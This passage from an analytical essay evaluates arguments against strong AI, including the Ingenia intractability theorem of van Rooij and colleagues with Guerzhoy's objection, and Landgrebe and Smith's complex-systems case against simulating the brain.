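The theorems were correct, but many able people drew the wrong conclusions from them. Wyeth blames the picture of a computer that came with the theory. Logicians imagined a program as a fixed, finite set of instructions that runs without outside input and prints its results on a tape. Gödel's theorem shows that no such program can list axioms that settle all of arithmetic without contradiction, and some mathematicians inferred that machines could never take over proposing new axioms. But people choose axioms to fit what they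 find in the world, and computers can also take in a large, continual stream of data and adapt to it.

Wyeth's preferred explanation of what went wrong is that logicians did not study learning, particularly methods that sometimes fail. An algorithm, in the classical sense, has to solve its problem correctly every time. A learning method usually works but can be fooled, and theorems about perfect correctness do not limit how often it succeeds. Wyeth finds a second explanation, that logicians thought of inputs as small and tidy, less convincing. Turing's universal machine takes a description of any other machine as its input and then imitates it, so the founders of the subject knew how rich an input could be.

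This account oversimplifies the history. Turing wrote about machines that learn and make mistakes, and Rabin, a few years after his paper on theoretical impediments, helped to pioneer randomised algorithms, including a test for prime numbers that has a small chance of error. The contrast can also be overstated, because a trained model is still a finite program. If the statements it produces are always consistent, Gödel's theorem applies to those it can produce from a fixed body of data. New data can change its axioms, as can happen with a person, but data that a computer could have generated cannot take it beyond what is computable. Wyeth mainly questions the relevance of the logicians' work. In this account, they made no specific errors, but people went on to build a different kind of machine from the one the logicians had in mind.

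Wyeth does not offer a better theory. Computational learning theory does allow for occasional failure, but it has no convincing explanation of why large neural networks do well on examples they have never seen. Mathematicians can also prove very little about what a circuit of a given size cannot do. Some small circuits may do remarkable things for reasons that depend on mathematics centuries ahead of ours, or that have no short proof.

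## The claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

A sceptic who wants a proof against today's AI needs a theorem about learning, because theorems about fixed programs have little bearing on machines that learn. Van Rooij and colleagues offer such a theorem, which they call the Ingenia theorem after a fictional engineer. They conclude from it that technology companies are wrong to describe AGI as inevitable. They also draw a much stronger conclusion, that anything engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of a mind, such as language or reasoning.

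### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She collects examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. A learning method turns the examples into a program, which then has to respond to new situations as a person might.

Real engineers train mostly on text and images from the internet, with little record of who produced them or in what circumstances. Van Rooij and colleagues give Dr. Ingenia much better conditions:

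- Her examples are a random and unbiased sample of human behaviour.
- The examples contain no errors and nothing irrelevant.
- She can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- She needs only a small chance of getting a program that does slightly better than guessing.
- A program that meets this standard definitely exists.

The last condition follows from their assumption that human thought is a form of computation, since the algorithm human brains run would meet the standard. They also allow all the candidate programs to be fast, so the difficulty cannot come from running the finished AI. They argue that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

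### AI-by-Learning, stated formally

The formal version writes situations and behaviours as strings of binary digits.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | A situation |
| n | The number of binary digits in a situation, a measure of how complex it is |
| b | A behaviour, also a string of binary digits |
| D | The distribution that the pairs (s, b) come from; Dₙ is the version for situations of length n |
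| B | The set of all possible behaviours |
| Bₛ | The set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s |
| A | The algorithm that Dr. Ingenia ends up with; A(s) is its behaviour in situation s |
| L | The text of a program for A |
| K | The greatest length that L may have, set by the available memory |
| ε(n) | The margin by which A must beat guessing |
| δ(n) | The probability with which the learning method must succeed |

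The AI-by-Learning problem is then as follows. Given K and a way of sampling from D, find a program L, no longer than K, whose algorithm A satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

with probability at least δ(n). The probability on the left is over situations drawn from Dₙ, and δ(n) allows for bad luck in the examples. The bars count the members of a set, so |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of someone who picks behaviours at random. Van Rooij and colleagues assume for simplicity that it is the same in every situation.

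The functions ε and δ can be as small as Dr. Ingenia likes, provided that they are "non-negligible". This means that for some fixed power d, they are at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. Suppose n is 100 and d is 2, so that ε and δ can both be 1/10,000. Suppose also that there are two possible behaviours, one of which is human-like, so that guessing succeeds half the time. Dr. Ingenia then solves the problem if one training run in 10,000 gives her a program that is right 50.01% of the time.

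### Perfect-vs-Chance

To show that this modest task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a number k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit. One of two things is true, and the task is to find out which:

1. Some fast program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
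2. No program of length at most k, however slow, predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The extra term in the second case shrinks much faster than a non-negligible function. For example, when n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the term is less than 1 in 10³⁰, while 1/n² is 1 in 100 million.

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard even to tell whether some short program predicts the digit y from the string x perfectly or no short program does better than guessing. The proof uses secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a secret among several people so that only certain groups of them can recover it. Here the secret is y, and x contains every person's share, each masked by a long random key that stays the same across examples. A program that contains the keys of a suitable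 group can unmask their shares and work out y, while a program too short to hold enough keys can only guess. Whether a short program can predict y therefore depends on whether a small group can recover the secret, and finding the smallest such group is NP-hard, even approximately.

### The reduction, step by step

The proof of the Ingenia theorem is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
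2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the only human-like behaviour in it, and set K equal to k.
3. Give M examples from this instance, and let it produce a program.
4. Test the program on fresh examples and count its correct answers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and keep the program with the best score.
6. If that program does clearly better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

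If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a probability of at least δ(n) of producing a program that beats guessing. With δ(n) = 1/10,000, the probability that 100,000 runs all fail is about one in 22,000. If no program of length k beats guessing, M cannot produce one that does, so the procedure gives a wrong answer only if a useless program passes the tests by luck. Larger tests make this less likely. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with n, so the procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, M cannot exist.

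The procedure makes random choices, so the contradiction depends on the assumption that no fast randomised method can solve NP-hard problems. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and both are unproved.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues think the theorem holds even though many people's experience of AI seems to contradict it. They argue that engineers produce every existing system either with a fast method or by stopping a slow one early, so no existing system can have solved AI-by-Learning. Each must make many errors, and nobody can keep those errors small. They call the systems that impress people "decoys", which look human in casual tests but fail strict ones, and they cite studies of speech recognition and language comprehension in which this happened. They add that a system may work in simple situations, where n is small, but its performance cannot scale up to situations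 as complex as real life.

They apply the same argument to language, reasoning and perception, since each has to handle an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind from separately made parts would not help. If engineers could make the parts and join them in a reasonable time, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

One problem with this account is that the theorem requires a learner to do only slightly better than chance. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text that a person wrote, and they already do this far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the texts are still too short for the difficulty to show. But the theorem describes only how the required resources grow with length, not the length at which they become impractical. That length could be as short as a paragraph or longer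 than everything a person reads in a lifetime.

They also conclude that AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", but a system can be wrong in that many situations and still have a low error rate. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, so a program that made a mistake on only one in a million of them would still be wrong on about 10²⁴.

The paper tells anyone who finds an AI very human-like that they are not testing it critically enough. This is often good advice, but as a general rule it makes the theory almost impossible to refute, because every success is blamed on a weak test. Such confidence would be reasonable only if the theorem really were about human behaviour.

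### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy argues that the proof fails because D changes meaning. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy's reply first appeared in 2024, and *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published it in 2026.

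The switch happens in step 2, which gives M a puzzle about masked shares and assumes that M can solve it. A method that learns human behaviour well might be useless at such puzzles, in which case the procedure would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The appendix to the original paper avoids this gap by requiring M to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof is then valid, but it is about learning every pattern that a fast program can produce, rather than human behaviour in particular. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that no fast method can do that, given standard assumptions.

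The theorem therefore shows that for every fast learning method, there is some distribution it fails to learn. The conclusion about AI requires that every fast learning method fail on the distribution of human behaviour in particular. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because different methods may fail on different distributions.

The same point undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier in several ways, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to work on every distribution. Guerzhoy points out that they have not shown that her task is easier overall than the real one.

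### The brightness test

Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw by applying the proof to an easy task. The situations are black-and-white photographs in which each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, and the correct behaviour is to say whether the average is above or below 128. The proof uses only one fact about D, that a fast program can sample from it, and this is also true of the labelled photographs. If the proof showed that learning human behaviour is intractable, it would also show that learning to sort photographs by brightness is intractable.

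But learning to sort them is simple. The learner calculates the average brightness of each example, finds the brightest photograph labelled "below" and the darkest labelled "above", and puts its cut-off halfway between them. It can mislabel a new photograph only if that photograph's average falls between those two, which would make it either the brightest "below" or the darkest "above" in the enlarged collection. After 1,000 examples, the probability is at most 2 in 1,001, or about 0.2%.

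Guerzhoy makes the same argument about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. This example is weaker than the one about average brightness, because a determined defender of the proof could still say that the task is intractable and that the engineers were somehow lucky.

### What the hard cases look like

Hirahara's paper shows another difference between the theorem and real AI. Hirahara notes that even in the hard cases, it is easy to find some rule that fits the examples, using Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations. The hard part is finding out whether a *short* program can do the same.

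The rule that Gaussian elimination finds is a list of which digits of x to add up, with y depending on whether the total is odd or even. The list takes about n binary digits, one for each digit of x. If the length limit K were well above n, this rule would always fit, so the "chance" case could never occur and there would be nothing to decide. In Hirahara's hard cases, the whole program therefore has to be shorter than about n digits, the length of a single situation.

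AI companies don't work under any such limit. A book of half a million characters takes up about four million binary digits, and large language models have billions of parameters. If Dr. Ingenia had that much memory, she could solve Hirahara's puzzles by Gaussian elimination.

However, as Hirahara explains, Valiant already saw that some patterns remain hard to learn even when the program can be much longer, if certain assumptions from cryptography are true. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore prove a similar theorem without the tight length limit by making stronger assumptions. Guerzhoy's objection would still apply, because the hard patterns would again come from cryptography rather than from anything people do.

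### Obstacles to a repair

A better proof would take a problem already known to be hard and reduce it to the problem of learning actual human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not say whether this is possible, but describes three obstacles.

**Defining human-like behaviour.** Proving a theorem about a distribution requires a mathematical description of it. One way round this would be to argue that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy reads both the paper and van Rooij's online comments as suggesting that the proof's restriction to distributions a fast program can sample is important. But that restriction excludes very little. It allows distributions full of strings no person would write, while real behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, nearly always follow the rules. The restriction also allows cryptographic hash functions, which scramble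 their input so thoroughly that nobody expects a learner to predict the output from examples. No one has shown that such patterns arise naturally in human behaviour.

A defender of the proof could reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including a hash function, so at least part of human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that this rescues the proof. People have small working memories and write down their intermediate steps, and if the training examples include those steps, the learning problem may become easy. If the examples leave them out, the problem becomes artificial, because anyone can make learning impossible by removing the right data. People may also carry out only algorithms that somebody has already described, or close variants of them. The instructions for well-known hash functions are public, so a system trained on those instructions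 would not need to infer the function from examples of its output. To repair the proof, a defender would have to identify a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable and also matters in its own right.

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner needs some built-in preference for certain patterns, called an inductive bias. Suppose the inputs are strings of ten binary digits, and a learner considers only rules of the form "yes if at least t of the digits are 1". Only 12 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible yes-or-no rules have this form, and four well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right one.

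The learner will be correct on all the other strings if the true rule has this form, but it may do worse than guessing if the rule doesn't. The brightness learner likewise succeeds because its designer built it to look only at averages.

Guerzhoy notes that inductive bias is not directly an issue in the existing proof, which covers every method at once by allowing every distribution. It would matter in a proof about the single distribution of human behaviour, because a method's bias might happen to suit that distribution. In the extreme case, a "method" could ignore the examples and simply print a suitable program. Dr. Ingenia's fifth condition guarantees that such a program exists, so for situations of any given length there is trivially a fast method that works, but nobody knows which method it is. Complexity theory measures how the effort of solving a family of problems grows, and it has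 no standard way of measuring how long a particular group of people will take to find one particular program.

Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find a suitable bias for strong AI, but nobody has proved that they can't. Citing David Hume, Guerzhoy adds that whether learning from experience works at all depends on what the universe happens to be like. An argument that such learning cannot work for human behaviour would therefore need evidence about our universe as well as mathematics.

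None of this shows that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

### Imitation and ability

Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" AI together, but AI-by-Learning measures only how human-like a machine's behaviour is. A chess program that always chose moves too good for any person to find would score zero. Strong AI requires human ability, and a machine can have that ability without using it the way people do.

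The difference also affects what a learner can learn from. Dr. Ingenia can use any method, but her only information about the world is a sample of human behaviour. Engineers have other sources of information. A game-playing program can learn by playing against itself, and a program that writes mathematical proofs can use a proof checker to test whether they are valid, even if no person has ever proved the statement. Even a repaired theorem about learning from human examples would not cover these methods.

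### The claim in 2026

In June 2026 van Rooij and Guest, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants or as theories of the mind. They say the 2024 paper showed that training AI up to human-level cognition is intractable, and conclude that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI. The preprint of their article does not mention Guerzhoy's objection. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" and will not even get close.

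These statements are stronger than the one from 2024, which was about the next few decades. The sun has about five billion years left, and the theorem doesn't imply any number of years. But their warning to psychologists doesn't depend on the theorem. As they point out, tide tables predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them, so a system could predict what people do without explaining how they think. That is a good reason to be careful about treating AI models as theories of human thought, and it would still be one if the models became as capable as people.

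Van Rooij and Guest also concede that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", and deny only that they can do so in general. This concession may cover a lot. Within six months, OpenAI had released its agents' solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Van Rooij and Guest could reply that proving a stated theorem is still a well-circumscribed task, but most of the work people do can be divided into such tasks. A machine that could do nearly all of them would be close to strong AI, whether or not it resembled a human mind.

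### What probability follows

To get from the Ingenia theorem to the conclusion that strong AI is very unlikely in the next few decades, someone has to accept four further claims. The numbers are examples of the credence that a fairly sympathetic reader might give to each claim, supposing that the ones before it are true:

- NP-hard problems have no fast method, even a randomised one (0.97).
- Human behaviour is one of the distributions that no fast method can learn (0.2).
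- The difficulty sets in at the level of complexity that strong AI requires, and is too great for the computers of the next few decades (0.5).
- Engineers have no other way to reach strong AI, such as learning from something besides human behaviour (0.5).

The credence that all four claims are true is 0.97 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.05. If this reader would otherwise give strong AI a probability of 0.6 within the period, the argument lowers it to about 0.57. Other readers will choose other numbers, but they would have to be almost certain of all four claims to conclude that strong AI is "astronomically unlikely".

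The argument against inevitability is more successful, but it establishes much less. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that anyone who calls AGI inevitable should be able to name a method that is sure to produce it in a reasonable time, and nobody can. But prospectors sometimes find gold without a method that is sure to find it, so the lack of such a method for AGI shows only that AGI isn't inevitable, not that it won't happen.

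The theorem doesn't support the second claim, which is the most important one. It shows that unlearnable distributions exist, but doesn't show whether human behaviour is one of them. The best evidence on that comes from training models and testing them, and their success so far in predicting human text counts against the claim. Anyone who already knew from Valiant's work that some patterns are too hard to learn has no reason to change their estimate of the probability of strong AI after reading the proof.

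## The argument that a physical brain can be simulated, and the case against it

Van Rooij and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. The main reason for believing this is Deutsch's argument that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical process, which would include whatever happens in a brain. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the brain is physical but reject this conclusion. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that strong AI is impossible because nobody can ever obtain the model of the brain that a computer would need to emulate it.

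### The Church-Turing thesis and Deutsch's principle

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed precise definitions of what people can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer) can calculate anything that a person with unlimited time and paper could calculate in this way. The thesis has no formal proof, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea, but the main attempts to define it have all led to the same set of functions. Because the thesis is only about procedures, it does not settle whether a physical system such as a brain or a thunderstorm does something that no procedure can reproduce.

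In 1985 Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This claim, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, covers brains and thunderstorms. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) explain in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that Turing's own machines cannot meet this standard for quantum systems, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could.

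An ordinary computer can still approximate a quantum computer as closely as anyone likes, but doing so can take an enormous amount of time or memory. A full description of 300 quantum bits takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If simulating a brain required a quantum computer, the simulation would be less feasible but still possible.

The argument for strong AI then has four steps:

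1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. The laws of physics govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the state of a closed system after a time t is U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) applied to its state at the start. H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy, and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as accurately as anyone requires.
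4. A simulated brain with suitable inputs and outputs would have the abilities of a real one.

People sometimes object to step 4 by pointing out that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and strong AI needs to produce only answers, plans and instructions to machinery.

The claims behind this argument differ in how certain they are:

| Claim | Status |
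|---|---|
| One Turing machine can imitate any other | Theorem |
| A Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can by a mechanical procedure | Thesis without a formal proof, almost universally accepted |
| A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system | Conjecture about physics |
| The brain obeys the laws of physics | Scientific claim, which Landgrebe and Smith accept |

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review of the book, states Deutsch's principle conditionally: quantum computers can emulate every physical process if quantum mechanics is sufficient to describe reality. Nobody knows whether it is, because physicists have no established quantum theory of gravity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, makes a similar assumption about Turing machines, calling it a widely accepted conjecture and mentioning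 Penrose as a dissenter.

A weaker principle than Deutsch's would be enough for strong AI, namely that a computer can simulate a brain well enough to preserve its abilities. This could be true even if computers couldn't simulate black holes. Brains work at body temperature, where their molecules constantly jostle one another, so a simulation whose errors were smaller than these disturbances should think about as well as the original.

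### A model that nobody can obtain

The argument in Landgrebe and Smith's book, slightly condensed, is this:

1. Strong AI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
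5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Strong AI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call strong AI "impossible", meaning that it will never happen. They hold that machines cannot achieve even the general abilities of a crow, and they compare strong AI to a perpetual motion machine. The second edition of their book (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument.

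They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. The philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the seven features of a complex system that the book describes. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, summarises them roughly as follows:

- The system evolves, gaining and losing parts and kinds of parts.
- Different parts interact in different ways, whereas mass and velocity are enough to describe how planets interact.
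- Several of the basic physical forces act at once.
- The system is non-ergodic, so averages over its possible states do not predict its path.
- Energy from outside keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

The weather has many of these features. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a computer can emulate a mind only partially, the way a forecast emulates the weather.

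In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith give three replies to the argument from physics. First, they point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and say that modern physics doesn't support it because most physical models fit only artificial or idealised settings. Their main reply is that a simulation needs the right H and the right starting state. For a brain, that means describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings the brain exchanges energy and information with. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one course of events, not predict what happens in an open environment.

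The reply about missing data is good. Storing one byte for each particle in a brain would take 100 trillion terabytes, and a full quantum description would be vastly larger. Simpler models may not need this detail, but they have also been hard to build. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped all the connections between them but still could not model the worm's behaviour in 2023.

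However, Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known. They also say their view is compatible with simulability in principle. If so, a program with the abilities of a human brain may well exist, and the dispute is about whether anyone can find it. Their argument is therefore about feasibility, whereas no program that solves the halting problem exists.

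Their point about open environments is weaker. People can't predict an open environment either. A simulated person with a camera, a microphone and a robot body would face the same surprises as a real person and should cope about as well.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

The 2026 paper relies most heavily on non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time in a single run is the same as the average over all possible runs. For a quantity X(t), this means that

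(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

where E[X] is the average over all runs. Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls a die for a year will get an average close to 3.5, and so will a large crowd in which everyone rolls once.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 or shrinks by a factor of 0.6, with equal probability. The average growth factor over many players is

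½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large crowd rises by 5% per round. But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth factor per round is therefore √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a fall of about 5%.

Both figures are correct, because a few very lucky players pull up the average. A player who starts with £100 has £225, £90, £90 or £36 after two rounds, with equal probability. The average is £110.25, but three out of four players have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,150, the median player has about 52p, and only about 14% of players are ahead.

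The relevance to AI is that machine learning estimates future errors from past ones. A learning method looks for a program f with a low average loss on its n examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far f's output for the input xᵢ is from the correct output yᵢ. This average is a reliable guide to performance on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so new cases will always come from a different distribution, and good results in training and testing guarantee nothing about the future.

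Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but non-ergodic processes are not always hard to model. A program of a few lines can simulate the gamble perfectly. They acknowledge that the example is simple and say it does not generalise to real complex systems. But then non-ergodicity alone cannot be what makes those systems impossible to model.

A non-ergodic process can also be easy to learn. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Someone draws one coin and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the average over all possible runs is 50% heads, but any single run settles near 90% or 10%. After 20 tosses, a learner will almost certainly know which kind of coin it is and can make good predictions from then on. Learning works here because the past contains useful information about the future, which people also need in order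 to learn.

### Universal approximation

Another theoretical argument for strong AI starts from results that George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. They proved that simple neural networks are universal approximators. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε > 0. There is a network with a single hidden layer whose output g(x) satisfies

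|f(x) − g(x)| < ε

for every x in the region. If intelligent behaviour is a function of this kind, from inputs to outputs, some network can imitate it as closely as anyone likes.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. This is correct, and the network might also have to be impractically large. They add that the theorem covers fixed functions on bounded regions, while the world is open and human responses keep changing.

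The point about changing responses is less convincing. Someone may answer the same question differently on Tuesday than on Monday, but by then they have had another day's experience. A fixed function can allow for this if its input is the person's whole history rather than just the latest question, and the history of one lifetime is finite. The theorem is therefore an answer to the claim that neural networks cannot represent intelligent behaviour.

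### From one brain to every machine

Even if nobody ever has a predictive model of the brain, strong AI is impossible only if emulating the brain is the only way to build it. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that most AI researchers want to reproduce what the brain does and don't mind whether the machine does it in the same way. Human ability also covers a range, and a machine only has to get within it. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport points out that human drivers don't have it either, and suggests asking whether the cars have fewer serious accidents.

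Landgrebe and Smith reply that they don't require an emulation to be perfect, and that mathematics cannot model a complex system well enough for even an imperfect one. But they still assume that engineers must start from a model of the brain.

Simon accepts, for the sake of argument, that some complex systems cannot be modelled accurately and that brains are among them. Nobody can predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a computer can generate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes typically do. Similarly, a program could have human-level intelligence without duplicating any particular person. Simon notes that nobody can duplicate a particular artificial neural network without knowing its exact parameters either, yet such networks are certainly computable. Simon also cites the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that people used to make music even though it could not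 reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer.

The book also stresses that people cope in a world full of complex systems. Simon replies that if coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, markets and elections, people do not cope. For example, they pack both sun cream and an umbrella because they don't know which they will need. If coping means muddling through like this, people can do it with rules of thumb, which computers can follow too. Landgrebe and Smith deny arguing from coping in the way Simon describes, but in 2026 they still defined intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". This definition overlooks the preparation people get from childhood and from hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

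The premise that engineers need a predictive model also confuses two meanings of "model": a set of equations that people understand and use to make predictions, and any program that a computer runs. AI companies already build systems whose behaviour they can't predict from equations. They train networks with billions of parameters, then test them to find out what they can do. Landgrebe and Smith call these networks "huge implicit models" and deny that they can ever capture a complex system as a whole. They may be right, but that is a claim about what machines can learn, which the mathematics of complex systems doesn't settle.

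Landgrebe and Smith's materialism also weakens their comparison of strong AI to a perpetual motion machine. If the brain is entirely material, some arrangements of matter have human intelligence, and about eight billion of them exist, while no one has ever seen a perpetual motion machine. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a reason why computers in particular cannot be intelligent, and they argue that computers are logic systems. But a system with simple rules can behave in very complicated ways. Simon mentions the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. In general, the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it.

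A reader might assign a probability of 0.8 to the claim that nobody will ever have a predictive model of a whole brain, and 0.1 to the claim that strong AI requires one. If the two claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.08. A probability of 0.6 for strong AI would then fall to 0.6 × 0.92, or about 0.55.

### A prediction about unseen text

Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence that AI systems are becoming generally capable. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with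 less risk of memorisation, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

The scores are unreliable because memorised answers make a model look better than it is, while some of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions and made it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a bad test does not show that an ability is missing.

They predict that tests using constantly renewed, non-ergodic data that developers have kept out of training would show that machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training material. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word.

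The prediction is false if taken literally. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a training set of 100 trillion tokens contains at most 10¹⁴ of them. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but no training set could include all the sensible ones. Almost every long message that someone types is therefore new, and language models deal with such messages all the time.

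Landgrebe and Smith probably mean new kinds of problem, but the evidence from 2026 counts against this version too. Genewein and colleagues list several recent AI achievements besides those in mathematics. One system translated Bun, a software project with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language into another in less than two weeks. Another found nearly a thousand security vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, checked them and drafted fixes. The training data cannot have contained these solutions, because they did not yet exist. The same is true of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, six weeks after Landgrebe and Smith's paper.

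They could reply that mathematics and programming have fixed rules, and that the prediction is about open-ended situations such as a long conversation or a political crisis. That would make the prediction much harder to check. They give no date or pass mark, and don't say how well people would have to do on the same test. A sceptic could also attribute any success by a machine to similar examples in its training data. A fair test would put people and machines in the same unfamiliar situations and compare the results, because people make many mistakes in such situations too.

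### Evolution as an existence proof

Evolution produced human intelligence without a mathematical model of the brain, which shows that a physical process can produce human abilities without a designer who predicts the result. Landgrebe and Smith reply that engineers cannot reproduce this process, because nobody can model evolution either. But training a neural network, like evolution, works by making many small changes and keeping those that help, and engineers can do that without modelling the history of life.

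The existence of people does not prove that a digital computer can have their abilities. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) considers the possibility that physics is uncomputable in some way that matters, but thinks the part of the world relevant to people is mainly computable. Hutter takes more seriously a possibility involving Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. The first n binary digits of Ω contain enough information to solve the halting problem for every program of up to n digits, so no program can calculate all of Ω's digits. Hutter suggests that evolution's enormous search may have stored something like Ω in our genes. If so, engineers might be able to copy the information from genes or brains, but could not derive it efficiently from a simple definition of intelligence. This is speculation, and a human genome could hold less than a gigabyte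 of such information.

Evolution might also be evidence about how hard it is to produce intelligence. Guerzhoy's dilemma can be restated as three possibilities: producing creatures with human-level language is tractable, P equals NP, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ, as a minority of experts do, than to believe in such an unlikely event, but also mentions a selection effect as a possible explanation for the event.

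However rare intelligence is, all intelligent observers will find that it evolved on their own planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have no one to observe them. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) examines this problem in detail. Suppose that the universe has 10²⁴ suitable planets, and that intelligence appears on one in ten of them if it is easy to evolve, but on one in 10²⁰ if it is hard. Observers would exist in both cases, on about 10²³ planets in the first and 10,000 in the second, and they would all find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. On this reasoning, the probability of that observation is practically 1 under either hypothesis, so it doesn't favour either one.

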